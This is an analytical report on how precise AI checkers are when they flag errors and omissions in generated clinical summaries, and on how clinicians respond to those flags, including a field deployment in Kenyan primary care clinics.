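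Bedi and colleagues used a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, and had GPT-5 label the errors. They found error rates of 4.4% for visit notes, 6.1% for hospital-course summaries, 6.6% for radiology reports and 8.5% for discharge summaries. The discharge summaries drew on an average of 24.5 notes each, which leaves more room for mix-ups. But the radiology findings averaged only eight sentences, so length can't be the whole explanation.

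The summarizing model and its instructions are likelier reasons for the gap between the two studies than the type of document or GPT-5's strictness. The type of document doesn't fully explain the gap, because the visit notes with a 4.4% error rate also came from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-5 also doesn't seem to have been stricter than a doctor, since two clinicians who labeled 465 of the visit-note sentences considered 6.0% and 6.9% of them unsupported, more than GPT-5 did.

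Clinicians can also disagree about which statements are unsupported. Of 228 hospital-course sentences, one clinician marked 12 as unsupported and the other marked 6, but they agreed on only 4.

An unsupported statement can still be true. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) used two sets of 100 patient summaries in which medical experts had marked every unsupported passage. These passages made up 7.33% of the text in summaries written by doctors and 2.05% in those written by a language model. The experts checked each summary only against a narrative of the hospital stay, and the doctors had probably included things they knew from other sources.

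Many errors are also minor. Asgari and colleagues judged that only 84 of the 191 unsupported sentences (44%) could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

### CARE's flags on clinical documents

CARE scores each sentence by prompting GPT-5-mini five times to judge whether the record supports it. Each answer counts as 1 for supported, 0.5 for partly supported or 0 for unsupported, and the score is the average. Bedi and colleagues set the flagging threshold so that at most 15% of summaries should contain an unsupported sentence without a flag.

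In hospital-course summaries, CARE flagged an average of 2.3 sentences per summary, or 13.5% of the text, and caught 85.7% of the unsupported sentences. Because 6.1% of sentences were unsupported, the share of flags that were right is 0.857 × 0.061 ÷ 0.135, or about 39%. One hundred such summaries would have about 230 flags, 89 right and 141 false, and about 15 errors would go unflagged. The false-positive rate, the share of supported sentences that were flagged, works out at 8.8%.

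The table gives the same calculation for all four kinds of clinical document. Bedi and colleagues did not report the precision of these flags, so the precision figures here are derived. They are approximate because the base rates cover all the documents, while the other figures are averages over repeated test samples.

| Document | Base rate | Flags per summary | Sentences flagged | Sensitivity | Precision (derived) |
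|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | 4.4% | 3.7 | 13.7% | 87.5% | 28% |
| Hospital course | 6.1% | 2.3 | 13.5% | 85.7% | 39% |
| Radiology report | 6.6% | 1.2 | 24.4% | 82.9% | 22% |
| Discharge summary | 8.5% | 8.1 | 22.6% | 94.9% | 36% |

Radiology reports have a higher base rate of errors than hospital-course summaries, but a much smaller share of their flags are right, because CARE flagged about 20% of their correct sentences.

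These figures use GPT-5's labels as the ground truth. CARE's sensitivity remains high when measured against clinicians' labels instead. In a sample of 46 documents, it flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) that clinicians had marked as unsupported. Its precision is less certain. Assuming CARE flagged the usual 13.5% of the 228 hospital-course sentences, about 32% of its flags were right according to one clinician and 19% according to the other.

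One of the visit notes that Bedi and colleagues reproduce is for a patient with heart failure who had become short of breath while playing tennis. CARE flagged 6 of the note's 33 sentences, all about what should happen next. Two of the six were unsupported: an instruction to monitor his blood pressure and a promise that a nurse would explain his medications. The other four flags were false, including one on advice to avoid salty food. A doctor might reasonably leave all six sentences unchanged.

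In the study by Asgari and colleagues, 44% of errors were serious. If the same share applies to hospital-course summaries, and CARE catches serious and minor errors equally well, only about 17% of its flags on those summaries would mark a serious error.

### The cost of missing fewer errors

CARE flags more sentences as the tolerated risk of a missed error falls. Bedi and colleagues tried risk targets from 5% to 50% of summaries. They also compared the threshold for their 15% target with a common default, which flags a sentence if its score is 0.5 or lower.

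| Document | Threshold | Sentences flagged | Summaries with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital course | Default | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Hospital course | Set for the 15% target | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Visit note | Default | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| Visit note | Set for the 15% target | 13.7% | 12.2% |

A hospital-course summary has about 17 sentences, so moving from the default to the stricter setting adds about 43 flags per 100 summaries. About four fewer summaries then contain a missed error, or roughly ten extra flags for each summary that no longer has one. For visit notes, the figure is about nine. By comparison, CARE raises about 2.6 flags in total on hospital-course summaries for each error it catches. The extra flags are much less likely to be right than the first ones, as in the invented example of 100 statements.

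The threshold can't always be adjusted finely. An average of five answers has only 11 possible values, and many sentences have the same value, so a small change in the threshold can add many flags at once. This is probably why only 5.7% of radiology reports had a missed error when the target allowed 15%. The next threshold down would have removed too many flags.

### How much the choice of checker matters

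Bedi and colleagues also tried other checkers and set each one's threshold for the same 15% target. These included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, and Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that hospitals can run on their own computers. Three others were older kinds of program. AlignScore rates whether one text is consistent with another, a DeBERTa model predicts whether one text follows from another, and a BERT model measures how similar two texts are. The table shows the results for hospital-course summaries.

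| Checker | Flags per summary | Sentences flagged | Sensitivity | Precision (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2.3 | 13.5% | 85.7% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 14.5% | 88.7% | 37% |
| AlignScore | 10.0 | 58.7% | 82.2% | 9% |
| DeBERTa | 10.4 | 61.2% | 81.2% | 8% |
| BERT | 14.5 | 84.8% | 87.1% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.1 | 100% | 100% | 6% |

Flags placed at random would have a precision of about 6%, so the last two checkers are no use here. A weak checker can meet a strict target for missed errors only by flagging nearly everything. The choice of checker therefore changes the number of flags far more than moving from the default threshold to the stricter one does. Hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers are at a disadvantage, because the four checkers that Bedi and colleagues ran locally were the four worst.

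GPT-5-mini may have had an unfair advantage because a closely related model, GPT-5, labeled which sentences were wrong. But Gemini, which comes from a different company, did almost as well.

A checker called CuraView appears to be much more precise. It organizes a patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results into a network of linked facts, then compares each sentence with the relevant part (Ye, He and colleagues, *CuraView*, 2026). For sentences that contradicted the record, it had a sensitivity of 90.9% and a precision of 76.5%. When the count also included claims with no support in the record, the figures were 83.5% and 81.2%.

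The precision figures don't apply to ordinary summaries, because a program inserted the errors, for example by changing 81 mg of aspirin to 325 mg. By default, the program rewrites 40% of sentences. If 40% of the 1,103 test sentences were wrong, CuraView's overall results imply a false-positive rate of about 13%. With that rate, if only 6.1% of sentences were wrong, its precision would be about 30%, lower than CARE's. If fewer than 40% of the test sentences were wrong, precision would drop less.

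Ye and colleagues also ran CuraView on 25 summaries by Meditron-7B, a medical language model, without inserting any errors. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) and classed 38 of the 45 as invented facts. Invented facts were the error type it identified worst in the main test, with a score of 0.11 out of a perfect 1. No clinician checked the 45 flags, so many of them could be false. In one false alarm from the main test, CuraView flagged a sentence saying that a patient had received intravenous fluids. The discharge instructions implied this treatment, but the procedure records didn't mention it.

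The tests are more useful for comparing checkers on the same text. Qwen3-Plus, a large general model used in the same system, had nearly the same overall sensitivity (83.3%) as the specially trained model that produced CuraView's results (83.5%). But it raised 84 false flags for every 100 right ones, compared with 23 for the trained model. Some of the trained model's advantage might disappear on real errors, because the program that inserted the test errors also produced its training examples.

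### Why a better summarizer makes each flag less credible

Suppose a hospital keeps CARE's checker and threshold but switches to a summarizer that makes fewer errors. The table assumes 17 sentences per summary and holds sensitivity at 85.7% and the false-positive rate at 8.8%. All the figures are derived.

| Base rate | Flags per 100 summaries | Right flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
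| 6.1% | 230 | 89 | 141 | 39% |
| 3% | 189 | 44 | 145 | 23% |
| 1.47% | 169 | 21 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.5% | 156 | 7 | 149 | 5% |

At the error rate that Asgari and colleagues measured, precision falls to about 13%, so a clinician who checks the flags would find an error in about one of every eight instead of two of every five, even though the summaries are much safer. The number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all the sentences were already correct.

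Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a checker that estimates how uncertain a language model is about each word of a summary. They trained and tested it on both the doctor-written summaries and the generated ones, which had less than a third as much unsupported text. The chance that the checker would rank an unsupported word above a supported one, which doesn't depend on the base rate, stayed at about 0.9. But roughly its average precision across all thresholds fell from about 0.5 in the doctor-written summaries to between 0.2 and 0.3 in the generated ones. The two sets differ in other ways too, but the formula would predict this drop.

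Unsupported statements may already be very rare in routine use. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians found only 5 unsupported statements. If each summary had 17 sentences, CARE's checker would raise about 220 false flags and 4 correct ones, a precision of about 2%. The clinicians may have missed some errors, but precision would still be low unless they missed a great many.

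The false-positive rate may change with the summarizer. Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama-3.3-70B with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and reset the thresholds each time. To meet the same target, CARE had to flag 37% to 62% of sentences in visit notes and hospital-course summaries, up from about 14%. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these models write more sentences that the checker rates as only partly supported.

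In GPT-5's hospital-course summaries, CARE flagged 44.8% of sentences and caught 95.2% of the unsupported ones. For 39% of those flags to be right, about 18% of the sentences would have to be unsupported. Either GPT-5 made about three times as many errors as Llama, or the flags on its summaries were much less precise. A hospital that upgrades its summarizer could therefore get more flags, and those flags could be less credible.

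### Omissions

Omissions seem to be more common than unsupported statements. The same evaluation of 147 chart summaries found 46 omissions. Asgari and colleagues found that the notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the consultations. Of these omissions, 286 (16.7%) were serious, compared with 84 serious unsupported sentences.

Omissions are also harder to flag, because the checker has to search the whole record and decide what is important. CARE gives a sentence in the record a blue flag only if it passes two thresholds, one for importance and one for being left out of the summary. Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds so that CARE should miss no more than 15% of a record's omissions on average.

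To meet that target, CARE had to flag 62% of the source sentences for hospital-course summaries (71 per record) and 66% for discharge summaries (236 per record). A physician who read them all would read most of the record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. About 19% of the flagged sentences in the discharge records repeated something CARE had already flagged, because clinicians often copy text from one note to the next. Even so, CARE missed at least one omission in 63% of hospital-course summaries and 94% of discharge summaries.

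About 22% of CARE's flags on hospital-course summaries are correct, assuming that 15% of source sentences are omissions, the share GPT-5 identified in a sample of 16 records. Thresholds that balanced precision against sensitivity, with no limit on missed omissions, reduced the flags from 71 to 30 per record. About 35% of flags would then be correct, but CARE would catch only 59% of omissions instead of 90%.

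Part of the difficulty is defining an omission. GPT-5 rated importance partly by what a clinician had included in the original summary, and classified 61% of the important sentences as missing from the generated discharge summaries. But a summary a tenth as long as the record has to leave out a lot, and many of these omissions may be details a physician would be happy to do without.

Lin and colleagues' OmitEHR limits the number of flags instead of the number of missed omissions. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from the notes a clinician would cover in the hospital-course summary. For a new patient, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary, and a language model checks whether the draft covers them. On average, about 25 are missing, and OmitEHR ranks them by importance.

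Two clinicians independently reviewed the top 10 candidates for each of 25 generated summaries. Of the 250 candidates, at least one clinician confirmed 56.4% as clinically meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. One clinician confirmed 47% and the other 38%. These individual rates are closer to what a single physician would experience. When GPT-5-mini replaced the trained model in judging importance, at least one clinician confirmed 33.2% of candidates, and both confirmed 6.8%.

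| Candidates shown per summary | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 20% |
| 3 | 61% | 29% |
| 5 | 64% | 31% |
| 10 | 56% | 28% |

OmitEHR's precision barely depends on how many candidates it shows, unlike CARE's. The sixth to tenth candidates were nearly as good as the first five, so there were probably more omissions further down the list. The top-ranked candidate was no better than the rest, although that result is based on only 25 sentences. Showing three candidates instead of ten would save physicians time but would not make the flags much more credible.

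Most rejected candidates were missing from the summary but not worth adding. Among candidates that at least one clinician rejected, the reasons included lack of importance for 82% and information already in the summary for 37%.

Nobody knows what share of all omissions OmitEHR finds, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission to measure it. The share may well be low. The 100 sentences OmitEHR selects include only about half of the sentences reflected in clinicians' own summaries, and it then shows at most 10. The precision figures could also be too high. Each candidate came with a generated explanation of its context, and Lin and colleagues included no deliberately poor candidates to test whether the clinicians would reject them.

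### How the flags compare with medication alerts

CARE's flags on unsupported statements were right 22% to 39% of the time, which looks better than some of the medication alerts described earlier. Only about a tenth of the allergy alerts in one study concerned a dangerous match, and pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

The comparison favors the flags because a flag counts as right if the sentence it marks is unsupported, while those alert figures depend on whether the danger was serious or the prescription needed changing. If only serious errors count, CARE's precision on hospital-course summaries is about 17%, and it would be about 6% with a base rate of 1.47%. That is much closer to the figures for alerts.

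In the chemical plant experiments, busy students tended to check alarms with a precision of 30% but ignored most of those with a precision of 10%. CARE's flags on hospital-course summaries now have a precision above 30%, but it would be close to 10% at the base rate that Asgari and colleagues found.

The number of flags could become a problem even if precision holds up. At 8.1 flags per discharge summary, a physician with just 89 summaries in 90 days would see as many flags as UCLA's least responsive physicians saw reminders.

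## How readers use flags on generated text

Physicians may respond differently to flags on a summary than to reminders and drug alerts. Flags differ from prescribing alerts in several ways, some of which should reduce fatigue and others increase it.

### How a flag differs from a prescribing alert

Flags usually don't interrupt the reader. A physician can sign a summary without dismissing each flag, so a page of flags should cause less overload than the same number of interruptive alerts. Desensitization could be worse, though, because readers could stop noticing colored sentences, as junior doctors in Australia sometimes did with passive alerts.

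Ignoring a flag also leaves no record. At Partners, a doctor who overrode a level 2 alert had to pick a reason, which a reviewer could later compare with the patient's chart. With flags, physicians record nothing whether they skip the statement or check it and find it correct. Because skipping takes no effort and nobody will ask about it, fatigue should be stronger and harder for a hospital to detect.

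Other differences favor flags. A prescribing alert questions a decision the doctor has already made, often for good reasons. Doctors have less reason to defend a sentence that a program wrote, so they should be less inclined to dismiss a flag on it. They can also check the sentence against the record, whereas a drug-interaction alert often concerns something that might happen to the patient later. Being able to check should reduce fatigue, as it reduced the cry-wolf effect in the chemical plant experiments.

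Flagging some sentences also implies that the rest are safe. This gives a physician in a hurry a reason to look at the flagged sentences first, which should reduce alert fatigue, but the physician may then read the rest less carefully. That matters less with a prescribing alert, because the physician has at least thought about the order, whereas they may be the first person to read a generated sentence.

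### A trial of CARE with three clinicians

In March and April 2026, Bedi and colleagues tested how clinicians use CARE's flags. The participants were three clinicians who co-authored the study. Each reviewed 25 documents, a mix of visit notes and hospital-course summaries, for 75 reviews. The researchers randomly assigned documents to appear with flags (37 reviews) or without them (38 reviews). The clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, and edited the summary.

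Reviews with flags had about 25 omission flags each. With GPT-5's labels as the answer key, 17.7% of the flags, or about four per review, marked real omissions.

| Share of real omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician highlighted it | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| CARE flagged it | – | 56.7% |
| Either or both | 50.4% | 79.0% |

Bedi and colleagues' main result is that the share of omissions covered rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with CARE, while review time stayed at about 11 minutes. But this measure counts an omission as covered if CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. If clinicians had ignored every flag and still found 50.4% of omissions, and the 56.7% that CARE flagged overlapped with theirs only by chance, the combined figure would be about 78.5%, close to the reported 79.0%.

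The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves is a better measure. It rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gains for the three clinicians were 1, 13 and 13 points.

Of all the omissions in reviews with flags, the clinicians highlighted 38% that CARE had flagged and 22.3% that it had not. They therefore highlighted roughly 67% of the flagged omissions and 52% of the unflagged ones. The 52% is close to the share they found in reviews without flags, so the flags don't seem to have made them search the rest of the record less carefully. The 67% may overstate how much the flags helped, because CARE might have flagged the more obvious omissions.

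The clinicians did not dismiss the omission flags, even though precision was low. They highlighted 52.2% of the sentences CARE had flagged, about three times the share that GPT-5 labeled as real omissions. Only 15.2% of their own highlights matched GPT-5's labels, so many flags that were false by those labels may have marked sentences a clinician would reasonably want in the summary.

The results for unsupported statements are less encouraging. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of these in reviews with flags and 47% in reviews without. But in the reviews with flags, they edited 51% of the unsupported sentences that had a flag and 58% of those that did not, so the flags can't explain the improvement. The overall figure of 56% is closer to 58% than to 51%, which suggests that most of the unsupported sentences had no flag. The trial used an earlier version of CARE, which was probably much less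 sensitive than the current one.

Clinicians left about half of the flagged errors alone, which could mean that they dismissed the flags. Some may instead have checked the record and decided the sentence was acceptable. This is plausible because clinicians often disagree about what counts as unsupported. The researchers did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag.

Edits also don't reliably show what a clinician noticed. One of the three clinicians rewrote most summaries from scratch, which would change flagged and unflagged sentences alike. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often reorganize and condense AI-written notes as well as correcting factual errors.

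The trial was too short to test for desensitization. Each clinician reviewed about 12 documents with flags and saw roughly 300 omission flags over two sessions. The trial also had no group with fewer flags per document, so it can't show whether clinicians would have paid more attention to each flag if they had seen fewer. The participants were co-authors, so they may have taken the flags more seriously than other clinicians would.

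It is also unclear whether the flags led to better summaries. GPT-5 relabeled 70 of the edited summaries, and by its labels, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. With flags, clinicians may have noticed more omissions but not added the missing information to the text.

### Highlights in code, translations and answers

Researchers have tested similar marks on other kinds of generated text. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) asked 30 programmers to correct code written by a language model. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) had 12 people use generated text, some of it containing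 planted errors, to answer quiz questions about fictional companies. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gave about 400 people a language model's advice on logic questions from a law school admission test, and half of the advice was wrong.

| Study | What was highlighted | How much | Effect on errors | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Code that programmers were likely to change | About 200 characters in three programs | 50% of tests passed, against 38% without highlights (could be chance) | 8.6 minutes, against 9.3 (could be chance) |
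| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Code that the model had considered unlikely | About 200 characters in three programs | 30% of tests passed, against 38% (could be chance) | 9.6 minutes, against 9.3 (could be chance) |
| Sarti and colleagues | Likely translation errors | 12% to 20% of the text | 16% to 20% more planted errors fixed | No consistent change |
| Kamei and colleagues | Unsupported or contradicted sentences | About 20% of sentences | 84% to 88% of answers right, against 78% | 11% longer with two colors than with one |
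| *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | Words the model was unsure of | Varied with the answer | 62% of wrong advice rejected, against 44% | Longer |

The programming experiment suggests that which code is highlighted can matter more than how much. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two kinds of highlight that covered almost the same number of characters. One marked code that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. Programmers changed 65% of this code when it was highlighted and 47% when it was not. The other marked code to which the model had assigned a low probability when generating it. Highlighting made little difference here, with programmers changing 26% of the code when it was highlighted and 23% when it was not. One programmer found these highlights so frequent that they were "noise" and ignored them completely.

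The comparison isn't perfect. The unlikely code was scattered through the programs while the likely edits were concentrated in a few places, so programmers may have seen more separate highlights of the less useful kind. Even so, the result favors checkers that estimate whether a statement is wrong over those that show how uncertain the model was.

Translators changed only 20% to 37% of the highlighted text, depending on the language and on how the researchers had chosen the highlights. With the highlights, they fixed more of the 13 serious errors the researchers had planted, such as reversed negations and altered numbers. But most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found them distracting because many marked no real mistake. A hospital that relied on clinicians' opinions of flags might therefore switch off flags that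 were working.

Highlights may help readers most with negation errors. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) found that bilingual readers caught more critical translation errors when the software highlighted differences in meaning. The improvement was clearest for negation errors, which readers without highlights often overlooked. A clinical summary that omits a "no" can list a symptom the patient does not have.

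More detailed highlights aren't always better. Kamei and colleagues tried marking suspect sentences in one color, using two colors to separate contradicted statements from unverifiable ones, and adding a short explanation to the two colors. Quiz accuracy was 84.4% with one color, 87.5% with two, and 86.9% with two colors and explanations. Readers tended to rank the more detailed versions as more useful. But they opened the source documents about 9 times per 20 answers with explanations, compared with 12 times with the two colors alone. The evidence for this difference is weak, but some readers said the explanations let them answer immediately. In a clinical summary, showing a passage from the record beside a flag may be safer than showing a generated explanation, because the reader still sees the source.

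Highlights can also make readers doubt the whole text. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people who saw uncertain words highlighted were better at rejecting wrong advice, but they followed only 52% of the good advice, compared with 66% without highlights. That drop could be due to chance, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A fixed reminder to verify the advice gave a better balance between trusting good advice and rejecting wrong advice. But each person answered only two logic questions, and the researchers acknowledge that people might learn to ignore such a reminder over time.

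### Whether readers neglect unflagged text

Some readers take a sign of confidence as proof that someone has already checked the text. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* One took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had verified its answer and saw no need to check it again. A physician could easily draw the same conclusion from an unflagged sentence, especially after hearing that a second program had checked the summary.

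Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether highlights raise or lower trust. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had initially rated a model's accuracy as low trusted it more after seeing that the highlights correctly marked its errors. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, a study of 4,927 Americans, Li and Aral (2025) found that highlights lowered trust in AI-written search answers, whether the highlights indicated high or low confidence.

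The difference may come from the highlights. In the earlier experiment, the researchers wrote the answers and scores by hand, so they could make the highlights match the errors. Li and Aral deliberately chose highlights unrelated to the quality of the information. Both experiments measured trust in the answer or the model as a whole, but a reader could lose trust in a summary overall and still skim its unflagged sentences.

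In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that labels showing confidence or sources slightly changed how people judged an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Clinicians get this feedback mainly on flagged text.

Readers' edits to unmarked text are more direct evidence of whether they neglect it. When the code likely to be edited was highlighted, programmers changed about 13% of the rest. The other results imply that they changed about the same share of that code without highlights, so there is no sign of neglect on average.

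In one programming task, the only highlight was on a single character. Deleting that character let the program pass every test but left a mistake in one unusual case. Three of nine programmers with the highlight submitted the flawed program, compared with two of eleven without highlights. Those three took 6.8 minutes on average, and the other two took 7.5. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

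The table shows how much of the unmarked text the translators changed, calculated from Sarti and colleagues' results. Both columns cover the same passages.

| Language | Unmarked text changed, without highlights | Unmarked text changed, with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 3% to 4% | 8% to 14% |
| Dutch | 11% to 12% | 6% to 8% |

Highlights seem to have made the Italian translators more careful with both highlighted and unmarked text. The Dutch translators who saw highlights changed roughly as much of the highlighted text as colleagues who didn't see them, but much less of the rest. This would be expected if they trusted unmarked text too much. However, only three translators per language worked without highlights, so their personal habits could explain the contrast. Some of the edits the Dutch translators skipped may also have been unnecessary.

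Over-trust does the most damage when the checker is wrong. In the main part of the experiment by Kamei and colleagues, the checker caught every planted error and about 85% of its highlights were right, so readers lost little by relying on it. In a final round, the researchers reversed the checker's labels for half of the answers. Readers got 78.6% of quiz questions right for those answers and 90.0% for the others, though the two sets of questions were different, which could account for some of the gap. Readers in the main experiment scored about 78.6% without highlights, so the wrong labels seem to have canceled the benefit of highlighting. There was no clear evidence that readers opened the source documents more often when the labels were wrong.

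Links to sources can create false confidence too. Li and Aral found that references made people trust AI-written answers more, even when the references were broken or invented. In a summary like MedAgentBrief's, where statements link to the notes they came from, the links could reassure physicians who never open them.

Clinicians may be more careful with documents they are responsible for. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, asked three physicians to review 24 generated reports about patients with chronic diseases. The physicians changed only about 8% of the content and found no serious safety problems, but did not rate the process as faster than writing the reports themselves. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that professional responsibility led the physicians to verify everything.

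The system in that study flagged urgent patients, not doubtful sentences, so it gave physicians no reason to skip part of the text. Each physician also reviewed only about eight reports, too few to show whether they would keep verifying everything in routine work. If they did keep verifying everything, flags could help them find errors but would not save much time. Therefore, if physicians sign summaries faster after a hospital introduces flags, the hospital should check whether they are still reading the unflagged text.

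## An AI checker that flagged clinical decisions in Kenyan clinics

Only three clinicians took part in the trial of CARE, but many more have used AI Consult, the program with the red, yellow and green display mentioned earlier. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it to check clinicians' decisions during ordinary visits. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians and have three years of training and a one-year internship.

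AI Consult flags possible mistakes in a patient's care, not in a generated summary. But clinicians saw its flags throughout their working day for months, and Penda recorded how they responded.

### From a button to a background check

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians mainly clicked the button for difficult cases, so a mistake in a case that looked routine could easily go unchecked.

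*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had used the button to ask for the AI's advice. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing after receiving it. The clinician's first notes contained a safety risk in 547 visits, and the advice removed or reduced the risk in 118 of them (22%). But 67 of the 115 harmful pieces of advice (58%) ended up in the final notes.

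Clinicians may have followed the bad advice because it often required no change to their notes, rather than because they preferred it. In most of the cases that reviewers considered serious, the model had failed to flag a problem, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. Following good advice usually meant changing the notes.

Penda introduced a second version in January 2025 that checks every visit automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a checkmark and yellow as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore.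 Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhea, although the stool test had found no parasites. The model returned red because the drug wasn't needed, and the clinician removed it.

### Thresholds made of words and examples

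Penda set AI Consult's thresholds by defining red, yellow and green in the model's instructions and adding example responses for each, since the tool has no numerical score to adjust. One example made missing vital signs a red flag, because a diagnosis is unreliable without them.

In early testing, the model also returned red too often when details were missing from the patient's history. The details were reasonable to ask for, but recording them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Korom and colleagues write that such over-triggering is immediately obvious in live use and that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts. They give no figures for how much responses to alerts fell.

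Some of the excess alerts had causes other than the threshold. Acknowledging a red alert could trigger a check of text the clinician was still typing, which produced another red alert because the text was unfinished. Engineers fixed this before the launch. Other alerts occurred because the program didn't match local practice. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the program at first flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

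Penda also considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green checkmark because, without it, clinicians had waited to see whether an alert was coming. Readers of a flagged summary could wait in the same way if they can't tell whether the checker has finished.

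Written thresholds are easy to fit to local practice. Bedi and colleagues set a threshold on CARE's numerical score for a particular rate of missed errors, which is harder to do with a written threshold.

### Eleven weeks of red flags

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For the second group, the program ran in the background and recorded the colors it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579.

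The researchers measured response mainly by the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. They also tracked visits that "started red", in which the first check of at least one part was red.

| | With AI Consult, at the start | With AI Consult, at the end | Without it, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that started red | 45% | 35% | 45% to 50% |
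| Visits left in red | 35% to 40% | 20% | 35% to 40% |

At first, showing clinicians the flags made almost no difference. Many clinicians were getting responses too late because the software slowed down when many people used it at once. OpenAI adds that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were. False alarms don't seem to be the cause, since Penda reviewed the red alerts and considered them generally good. During this period, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the program had returned several red alerts recommending oxygen and a new assessment. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

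Penda then sped up the software to an average response time of under three seconds. In March it began an intensive coaching program. Experienced colleagues at each clinic explained how to use the tool, and at meetings, staff discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how these compared with their peers'. It also asked clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient left to write them during the visit.

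The fall in the left-in-red rate from 35–40% to 20% overstates how much more often clinicians resolved red flags, because fewer visits started red. At the beginning, the left-in-red rate was about 83% of the started-red rate. If that proportion had stayed the same, the left-in-red rate would have ended at about 29%. So roughly half of the fall came from clinicians resolving flags more often and half from triggering fewer. The split is rough because a visit can start green and turn red later.

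Clinicians seem to have learned from the flags. The share of visits in which the treatment plan was first rated red fell by 10 to 15 percentage points with the tool and stayed flat without it. Some clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that avoided flags. Either way, a checker whose users learn from it will produce fewer flags over time, even if its threshold stays the same. This can't happen in the same way with summaries, because the physician who reads the flags didn't write the draft.

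The clinicians with the lowest left-in-red rates went from about 20% to zero, and those in the middle improved considerably. Those with the highest rates lost some of their early improvement toward the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged. In a survey, all 36 respondents who had the tool said it improved their care, but some complained of alert fatigue. One reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient couldn't keep any medicine down. The survey was anonymous and 21 clinicians with the tool didn't answer it, so the disengaged clinicians may be missing from it.

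### How often the colors were right

To check whether the colors matched real mistakes, 108 physicians rated records from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error in each part of the visit, by that part's final color.

| Part of the visit | Error rate when red | When yellow | When green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
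| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colors were informative for three of the four parts, but not for tests. Few visits ended with a red flag on tests, so the figure for red is imprecise, but yellow and green did not differ from each other either. A hospital that looked only at a checker's overall accuracy could miss a category like this, where flags take up attention without providing useful information.

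A third of the treatment plans with a green checkmark contained an error, so clinicians could not rely on the checkmark to mean that a plan was correct.

These figures only approximate the precision of the flags. The physicians judged the whole treatment plan, for example, and could have found a different error from the one the model flagged. They also agreed only modestly on whether there was an error, with agreement scores of 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

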